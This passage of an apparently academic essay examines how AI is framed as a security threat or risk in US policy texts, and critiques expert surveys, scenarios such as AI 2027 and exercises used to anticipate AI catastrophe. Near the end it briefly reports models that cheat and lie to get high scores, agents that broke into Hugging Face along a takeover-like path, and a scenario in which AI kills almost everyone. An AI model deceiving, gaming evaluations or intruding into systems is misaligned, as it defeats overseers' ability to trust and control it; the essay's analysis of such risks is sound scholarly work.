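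Corry insists that talking about risks in this way is not a form of securitisation. Later researchers mostly ignored this distinction. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, treat threat-based and risk-based securitisation as two forms of one process. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted their scheme to AI, with normal politics as a third category. The last two rows of the table apply the adapted scheme to an invented claim that a new AI model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids.

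| | Threat-based securitisation | Risk-based securitisation | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the problem | Something is about to do direct harm to what we value | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | People can measure, adapt and govern the matter |
| Aim | Defence | Better management and resilience | The most benefit, weighed against other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromises |
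| The claim about power grids | "A hostile state will use this model to black out our cities" | "Models like this, together with old grid software, make a blackout possible" | "How much should customers pay for a safer grid?" |
| Measures that seem to follow | Export controls, secret research, counter-attacks | Tests before release, software repairs, back-up power | A security standard based on costs and benefits |

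All three speakers could be right, and the measures do not strictly follow from what they say. For example, repairing the software would also keep out the hostile state. But someone who talks about a foreign attack will find it easier to win support for export controls than for an audit of the local electricity company.

The severity of a measure does not show which kind of reasoning produced it. Morsut and Engen give the Covid-19 lockdowns as an example of risk-based policy, because the authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. But closing schools and confining people to their homes is about as far from normal politics as a democracy goes in peacetime.

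### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how influential Americans turn AI into a security issue. Both work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study. They chose 25 texts by government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). Each text had to come from somebody with power or recognised expertise, through an established channel. For the government texts, they searched departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They also included texts with nuanced or contradictory views, to avoid picking only texts that supported a particular hypothesis.

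They then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They drew the initial codes from securitisation theory and added others after a first round of analysis. They mainly compare President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI with a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress. "Risk" made up 42.24% of all codings in the order. "Regulation" made up 20.32% in the order and 3.34% in the commission's report. "Militarization" made up 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report, which refers to China 696 times.

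Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the order is mainly risk-based and the report threat-based. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither category. In one of them, a 2024 speech on AI and sustainable development, Secretary of State Antony Blinken mentioned no enemy and nothing that needed protection.

The codes that appeared together partly support the division. Across all the texts, "risk" was about three times as common as "threat", with 1,135 codings against 383. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times, so it seems to belong with risk. But people who wrote about armed forces also used the language of risk. "Militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, which is close to the overall ratio.

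Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's structure and mandate shape its language, and that the president's politics may matter as well. They note that most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but call this evidence inconclusive. Other explanations fit the main comparison equally well. The commission wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and Biden signed his order almost a year after. An executive order also instructs agencies, so it naturally contains a lot about regulation, while a commission on national security writes about armed forces. Comparing only two documents can't show which of these causes matters. A better test would follow one agency under several presidents, or compare several agencies in the same year.

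The counts show even less about effects, because they do not record whether any audience was persuaded or what it then did. They also do not distinguish description from advocacy. "Militarization" reached 43.7% in a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, but its analysts inform Congress without recommending policies, so the figure mostly reflects the report's subject. The government texts were chosen because they discussed security or risk, so the study cannot show how much of American AI policy has been securitised.

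The language used to describe a measure can also differ from the legal power behind it. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, a requirement that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to ordinary practice in the drug and aviation industries. But the order based this mild requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War.

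Another study of official texts suggests that governments can use the same word for different policies. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms appeared within 15 words of one another in European, American and Chinese documents from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely tied to "health" in the European texts and to "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely tied to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same vocabulary. That may be too strong, since the European sample includes a detailed law and the Chinese one a diplomatic initiative, and such texts would differ even if the governments agreed. Still, the finding is a good reason not to infer much from a joint declaration in favour of "AI safety".

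### Is risk language better?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk language to threat language. They argue that risk language acknowledges serious dangers without creating a permanent state of emergency, and that it suits international agreements better. They hope AI will eventually become a matter of normal regulation. Their reasons are sensible but theoretical, and they did not compare what happened after officials used each kind of language.

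Research on climate adaptation is less encouraging. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) used documents, interviews and workshops to study how Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen prepare for floods. They found that risk-based approaches dominated, with technocratic methods and limited urgency, which they think may hinder the new strategies that climate change requires. They also found that these approaches depoliticised the subject, and call them "no less normatively worrisome" than classic securitisation. Rhinard and colleagues found cases in which risk-based securitisation passed as "business as usual", which makes it hard to object to.

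These findings may not apply to AI, because European cities have long experience of floods and nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. Counter-terrorism is a closer comparison in that respect, and a more worrying one, because the same kind of reasoning led to the Belmarsh detentions and wider surveillance in Britain.

Threat language also has an advantage that its critics tend to overlook, since a specific accusation can be proved false. If officials say that a certain group is trying to steal a model's weights, investigators may find that it isn't, and the measure against the group can end. A precaution against a risk can't be ended this way, because conditions that could lead to harm will always exist. Risk language still seems better for diffuse dangers, such as poorly tested models, provided that somebody states in advance what would end the precaution, but it would be too vague for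 theft by a known group.

### Humanity as the thing to protect

Macrosecuritisation is securitisation that aims to protect humanity rather than one state. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found it in most of the scientific and technical texts in their sample, though the demands in the texts differ.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statement as threat-based because it concerns extinction, calls for urgent action and puts AI next to nuclear war. But the signatories named no enemy or measure, and governments handle pandemics largely through public health agencies, so by the criteria in the table the statement could just as easily be risk-based.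 Its brevity probably made it easier for people who favored very different policies to sign it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, issued statements at Oxford in 2023 and at Beijing and Venice in 2024. The participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They thought technical research and a prudent international regime could reduce most of the danger and still allow the benefits. Their approach is clearly risk-based, since they propose long-term management and treat no country as the opponent.

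In his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, instead wants to protect the "free world", led by the United States. He sees the main threat as China winning the race to superintelligence, so he wants the government to secure the laboratories and eventually take charge of the work. He also fears that people could lose control of such systems, but he sees an American lead as the way to gain time for safety. The Beijing scientists could share that fear and still reject his remedy, since it would require Chinese researchers to accept losing the race.

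The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why appeals on behalf of humanity so often lose to appeals on behalf of a nation. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a security policy centred on humanity's survival and warned that the usual national-security approach could worsen threats to that survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, asked in response whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The question is fair because humanity has no government that could appoint someone to speak for it.

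Sears's later dissertation also starts from the premise that no world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, according to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial to him. They may agree if their leaders mainly fear the danger itself, but each puts its own power first if they mainly fear each other. Sears names three influences on which fear is stronger: the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of the people warning a government at home, and its leaders' beliefs about threats. His cases are the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

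The atomic case fits his argument well. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over dangerous atomic work, but it meant to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The biological case is less clear. The two powers agreed to ban biological weapons, but the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

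Great-power agreement is also almost the definition of success here, so the three influences have to provide most of the explanation, and three cases, one of them unfinished, are few to test them on. The influences do look unfavourable for AI, because China has been gaining on the United States, and companies and armed forces with an interest in faster development have good access to both governments.

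Rivalry may not be the only obstacle. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for a general audience, describes early disagreement about whether the bomb endangered humanity. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapons, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

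Nuclear deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer but far worse if it fails, and each generation of leaders can reasonably hope that the failure will come later. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, it would be about 4% over a president's four-year term and about 63% over a century. The same could be true of AI if keeping it safe turns out to be a continuing task rather than a problem solved once. On this account, the great powers could fail to act even if they had good relations.

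Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find existing explanations unsatisfactory and look instead at how people think about time. They point out that accepting a threat to humanity's existence means accepting that humanity's time may be finite.

### When national measures protect other countries

Measures a government takes for its own security can also protect the rest of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons. It might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. If these measures prevent someone from building a pathogen, they also protect neighbouring countries it could have spread to. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, makes a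 related point about nuclear weapons. National security is supposed to ensure survival, so a policy that ends in global catastrophe fails by its own standard.

Other national measures encourage a race between states. If one state uses AI for military purposes, or starts a crash programme to reach general intelligence first, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and everybody may then take less care. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because what makes one state feel safer makes another feel less safe. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Some instead model a technology race that combines the security dilemma with the uncertain outcome and first-mover advantage of a patent race.

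One way to distinguish the two kinds of measure is to ask whether a government would be glad if its rival adopted the same one. The United States and China would each be glad if the other screened DNA orders, but neither would welcome the other's Manhattan Project for AI. Limits on chip exports also fail this test, since their purpose is to keep chips from a rival.

An American rule to protect model weights, meant to stop China from copying the best models, would also keep those models from criminals and terrorists, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe. Both countries would benefit if China protected its weights too. But this protection also keeps out spies, and a rival that relies on spying for reassurance may become more nervous.

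Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also claim that states first gave up biological weapons out of self-interest and then negotiated the convention. That is true of the United States, which renounced them in 1969. The Soviet case is a reason for caution, because one country's example does not bind another, and nobody outside could check whether Moscow had followed it. Measures against AI-assisted weapons are worth taking even if no rival copies them, while a voluntary pause in development depends much more on what rivals do.

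Some people combine the two kinds of concern. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, lists hostile states and other malicious users alongside dangers to democracy, the rule of law and human control over AI, and argues that governments have to deal with all of them together. He writes that racing to beat an adversary could make the other dangers much worse. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* is more hopeful about self-interest. It argues that because no responsible country wants a catastrophe, cooperation may be possible even where formal regulation is out of reach. This argument is strongest for dangers that both governments believe in and that neither could use against the other, such as terrorists with a new pathogen. A superintelligent system fits that description only if both governments doubt that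 they could control it.

### American language since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and made it national policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance". In July his administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. This sounds like threat-based securitisation, with a rival, a deadline and a nation that must not lose.

The measures fit the scheme less well, because threat language is supposed to justify exceptional restrictions or secrecy, but here officials mainly used it to argue for fewer rules on AI companies, as did the companies themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what the companies told the government when it asked for advice on the plan. Amazon, for instance, wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security. The paper argues that such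 language turns choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival, which creates a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation.

Security language seems able to help remove restrictions as well as impose them, which the three-way table does not allow for. This seems more accurate than calling deregulation the extraordinary measure, because governments repeal rules all the time. The plan also went beyond racing and called for screening DNA orders and testing advanced models for national-security risks, both of which would fit under risk-based securitisation.

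The same government's shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 also mixed the categories. The jailbreak officials cited was a condition anybody might exploit, so it belongs with risk, but the measure was as exceptional as any the United States had taken against an AI company. Biden's government also mixed them, restricting chip sales to China in 2022, a year before an executive order that was mostly about risk. Some of the two presidents' documents do fit the idea that one speaks of threats and the other of risks, but it is a poor guide to what their governments did.

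## Expert surveys, scenarios and exercises as knowledge of the future

Officials who warn about AI need a way to picture the future, whether they describe it as a threat or as a risk. Anderson distinguishes three: calculating the future by expressing it in numbers, imagining it by telling a story as if the events had happened, and performing it by acting it out.

| | How people do it | What they get | What they cannot establish this way |
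|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Count past events, run models, or ask experts for probabilities and combine the answers | Figures, trends and graphs | Whether the figures are right, if there is no record to check them against |
| Imagining | Work out a plausible chain of events and write it up | Scenarios, often with dates and characters | How likely the events are |
| Performing | Give people roles and a crisis to manage | First-hand experience of the decisions, and lessons about what went wrong | Whether the crisis will happen, or would unfold as it did in the script |

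These practices often build on one another. A trend line may suggest a scenario, and the organisers of an exercise may turn that scenario into a script. By then the anticipated future can seem much better supported than it did at first, even if nobody has added evidence.

### Calculating a future

Insurers can model pandemics from data about past ones. Nobody has such data on AI catastrophes, so people who want numbers mostly ask experts, often through a Delphi survey. Researchers at RAND developed the method early in the Cold War. In one trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds of questionnaires, the answers ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody learnt whether the later answers were more accurate.

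A typical Delphi survey has five steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel of experts and write the questions.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts reconsider and may change their answers.
5. The organisers repeat the exchange until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is over.

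In a Delphi survey, anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one, and exchanging reasons helps experts who had misread a question. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a variant called the Policy Delphi, which maps disagreements instead of seeking a consensus. They asked 29 European experts on AI governance how desirable and how probable various policies were. The experts thought some of the policies they liked best, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen. Asking about desirability and probability separately makes it harder for people to confuse their hopes with their forecasts.

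For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to weapons. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

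The experts did this for two futures: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no further measures specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the later rounds the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and read one another's reasons.

Under business as usual, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, it still put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. Mitigation lowered the estimates most for dangerous capabilities, from 21.5% to 12%, and for competition between developers or states, from 16.6% to 7%.

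We can't add these percentages to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues also point out that they did not ask about the combined chance, and that catastrophes are probably correlated.

The definition of a catastrophe covers very different events. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so one expert may have been thinking of damage on that scale and another of the end of democracy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An average also hides how opinion is divided. If nine experts say 2% and one says 82%, the average is 10%, although none of them gave that estimate.

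The format may have raised the figures too. An expert with no idea how bad a harm would be might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among categories tend towards equal shares. Most of the panel's averages were well below 20%, so the experts were not simply guessing, but part of each figure could come from the number of levels they were given.

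In their notes, Saeri and colleagues call the figures a summary of expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and say that 10% is a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. The project's website and a summary by MIT Sloan present the result less cautiously. A heading on the website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The website adds that most risk-governance frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable and require action, a comparison the paper also makes. A heading in the MIT Sloan summary puts the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Engineers can compare a measured failure rate with a threshold in this way, but an average of opinions can't show that a danger exceeds a threshold, though it may be a good reason to investigate the danger.

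### Which measures experts expected to work

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts which mitigations would work, a question that Saeri and colleagues did not ask in their study a year later. The European Union was then preparing guidance for companies under its AI Act. The questions covered 27 measures and four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

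Support was highest for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70% to 91% of the experts agreed would be effective, depending on the kind of risk. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits. It was lower, at 51% to 78%, for red lines that would make a company halt development or release immediately. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible.

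Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that every measure was a legal requirement, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. This is a sensible way to compare the measures themselves, but it leaves out most of the reasons why regulation fails. An expert could believe that good audits would help but that the audits companies actually buy would be useless. Uuk and colleagues also asked whether the measures would be effective, but not how much of the risk each would remove.

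The two surveys are therefore harder to combine than policymakers might hope. In the later survey, experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities almost ten percentage points lower with "pragmatic" measures. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described those measures in one sentence, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. We can't infer from either survey how much safer a particular law on audits would make us.

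### Imagining a future

Most people who write scenarios insist that they are not predicting anything. Anderson describes four scenarios that the British government's Foresight programme published in 2006. They cover roads, railways and other infrastructure in a changed climate. One, "Tribal Trading", has empty cities and clusters of rural communities. It comes with an artist's impression, a timeline from 2005 to 2055 and short stories about the people who live there. The programme asked readers to compare all four scenarios and consider how today's decisions would turn out in each, and warned them not to use any one as a forecast.

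*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious scenario, intended to be predictively accurate. It describes an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending the company slows down in time, and in the other the AI eventually kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues used trend extrapolations, war games and expert advice. They wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded it and wrote it again.

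The title of *AI 2027* has misled many readers. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but they also thought it would more likely than not arrive later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is still an 80% chance of a later arrival.

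Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario depends on ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance, all ten will happen only about 35% of the time. Readers tend to find a detailed scenario more likely, because each step makes the next seem natural. Detail also gives critics specific claims to check, and Kokotajlo and colleagues deserve credit for providing so many.

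AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compared AI 2027's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so it moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added that a preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%.

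Some of the predictions were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Others were too bold. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the leading American companies at two months or less.

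The overall grade depends on several choices. The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. The mean across individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power, which the group considers less important than what AI can do. The group also found an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. The length of coding task that AI can handle had grown at 66% of the pace in the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying model. The 65% is therefore only a rough measure. The group says that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace, but admits that some were easy because they were already true when it published them.

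More importantly, none of the alarming events in the story was due in 2025. Someone who expects OpenBrain's real counterparts to run into trouble in 2027, or to keep their systems under control, could have made the same predictions for 2025. The grade is good evidence that Kokotajlo and colleagues understand the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about whether AI would turn against people.

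Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests a similar distinction. In 2021 he published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as almost entirely right. Its writer, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but he does list three errors. Two are technical or political developments that came earlier than Kokotajlo expected. The third is a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. One error doesn't prove much, but this one concerned a harm to society that seemed to follow naturally from what the technology could do.

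The AI Futures Project's forecasts became later over 2025 and then earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence arrives, but a government can't rebuild its policy every quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz gives more useful advice in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, and that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that or if it would fail should the crucial events come later. *AI 2027* can then be used as scenarios ordinarily are, as a test that a policy should pass whether or not anyone believes the story.

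### Performing a future

On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve former senior officials played members of the US National Security Council in an exercise called Dark Winter. In the script, attackers had released smallpox in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta. As the organisers fed them reports of new cases, the players had to decide who should get the limited supply of vaccine and what to tell the public. Five journalists from the BBC, CBS and other news organisations questioned them at a mock press conference.

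An exercise of this kind teaches people through experience, which a report can't do. Anderson draws on the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff, who found that Dark Winter showed its players where the country was vulnerable and created a sense of urgency about biological terrorism. Participants later told Senate and House committees of their surprise and horror at the lack of preparation. One of these witnesses was Sam Nunn, a former senator who had played the president.

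The witnesses at this hearing truthfully described how it had felt to manage an attack that had not happened, whereas witnesses usually describe real events. Part of their testimony was about the present, because in 2001 the United States did have vaccine for only a small fraction of its people. An official could have learned this from an inventory, but that would probably not have persuaded anybody to act.

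The exercise could not establish whether any terrorist had smallpox, or how fast it would spread. The organisers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which some epidemiologists later argued was too high. If an attack infects 3,000 people, the second round of transmission produces 300,000 new cases when each person infects ten others, but 27,000 when each infects three. The players were sincerely horrified, but the degree of their horror depended partly on an assumption they had no chance to test.

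By the end of 2001, the US government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The Dark Winter exercise may have contributed to that decision, but the September attacks and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the order, so we can't tell how much it contributed. The decision was easier to defend than one would expect from the exercise alone, because the case for a stockpile, like the case for other preparedness, does not depend on how likely an attack is.

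In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

Participants considered five scenarios for 2030, which the organisers had built from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

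- AI stalls near its present level but becomes easier to control.
- AI advances but stays short of general intelligence, and society comes to depend on it in fragile ways.
- Two or more developers have superintelligent systems they can control.
- A single developer has such a system.
- At least one superintelligent system is beyond anyone's control.

The workshop seems to have been closer to imagining than to performing, since the participants discussed written futures instead of managing a crisis hour by hour. That probably made it less gripping than Dark Winter, but it also made the futures easier to compare. Some policies suit one future and not another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would encourage people to adopt AI if progress stalls, for example, but would prevent anyone from developing an uncontrollable superintelligence. The stronger defences against cyberattack that they recommend for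 the stall would also be useful in most of the other futures.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly conclude that governments must start preparing now for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. They also recommend that nobody build artificial general intelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. The workshop can't have shown that such systems are likely, because the organisers had included superintelligence in three of the five futures before it began. They chose futures that would bring out neglected dangers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota are mostly clear about this and ask readers to consider "What if they occurred?" But they also write that the most challenging futures are increasingly plausible and could be only one or two years away. Those claims are forecasts and need evidence from outside the workshop.

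### Agreement and accuracy

Expert opinion is evidence about future risks, but its strength depends partly on whether experts have had past cases to learn from. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks such as misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, than about risks with past cases, such as cybercrime. Unfortunately, some of the strictest security measures concern dangers that have no past cases.

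The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, since an occupation is a collection of tasks.

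The definition of a catastrophe matters as much. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths rather than one million. Forecasters in those tournaments put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues also looked at forecasting platforms, and they consider their panel's judgements broadly consistent with other estimates to within an order of magnitude. That standard is generous, since it would count 1% and 10% as consistent.

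The choice of experts also affects the result. Of the 826 people Saeri and colleagues invited through channels they could track, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. Uuk and colleagues got answers from 76 of the 303 people they approached. Only 7.9% of those who answered worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those approached. The results from smaller panels, such as the 27 experts the United Nations surveyed about terrorism and AI, depend even more on who is on them.

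None of this proves that the experts exaggerate, since someone who has spent years studying biological weapons may worry more than an outsider because they know more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events, gave 0.38%. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates were still nearly as far apart as at the start.

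A Delphi survey usually produces more agreement than that. Experts may converge because they have learnt from one another, or because the charts show them where the middle is and they would rather not be far from it. Even sincere agreement adds less than it seems to if the experts have read the same papers. Suppose each expert's answer contains a personal error, typically of size *e*, and an error of size *s* that they all share. The typical error in the average of *n* answers is then

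√(s² + e²/n).

If each expert's personal error is typically 10 percentage points and the error they share is 5, the average of 272 answers is still typically wrong by about 5 points, and adding more experts would hardly improve it. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around their 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities. That range accounts for random variation in who answered, but not for a mistake shared by most of the field, so the true chance could lie outside it.

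### From benchmarks to catastrophes

Experts share some mistakes, and many have recently underestimated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent results on benchmarks, standard tests of what AI can do, suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025.

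Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as Todd says he did himself. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since most of what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Superforecasters may have done poorly because they usually do well by assuming that little will change, which works badly when progress is speeding up.

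But the errors go in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project, forecasters in a 2025 survey expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and it reached 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half of the revenue that leading AI companies later earned. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is growing. Todd and Naam could both be right, because benchmarks mostly consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is often untidy.

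If experts have underestimated AI progress, they may also have underestimated the chance of catastrophe, but a catastrophe requires more than a capable system. Somebody has to misuse it or lose control of it, the defences have to fail, and the damage has to spread. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will soon be able to design a dangerous virus, and a 20% chance of disaster if it can, which makes the overall chance 10%. If AI then gains that ability, the expert should raise the estimate to 20%, but only if the second figure was right, and success on benchmarks didn't test that figure. Better AI might also strengthen the defences.

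Forecasters can improve at predicting benchmarks because they soon find out how they did. A few months of test results can show that a forecast about coding was bad. Forecasters get almost no such feedback on catastrophes. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%, the first gives a decade without one a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so such a decade would barely favour the second forecast.

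People who expect the same benchmark scores may still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize. Accurate predictions of next year's scores will not settle their disagreement.

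### Whether to use probabilities of extinction

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. Forecasters have no record or model to calculate from, so they have only their own judgement. Scoring people's forecasts normally shows whether to trust their judgement, but it shows very little about how well they estimate rare disasters. Informed people's estimates also differ so widely that a government could find one to support almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates.

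In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the researcher Paul Christiano, who has been head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks we should probably slow down now. He points to models that cheat and lie to get high scores, and argues that the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover, though without the ambition to take over. These are good reasons to worry, but nobody could derive 50% from them, and another expert could accept them all and still estimate 5%.

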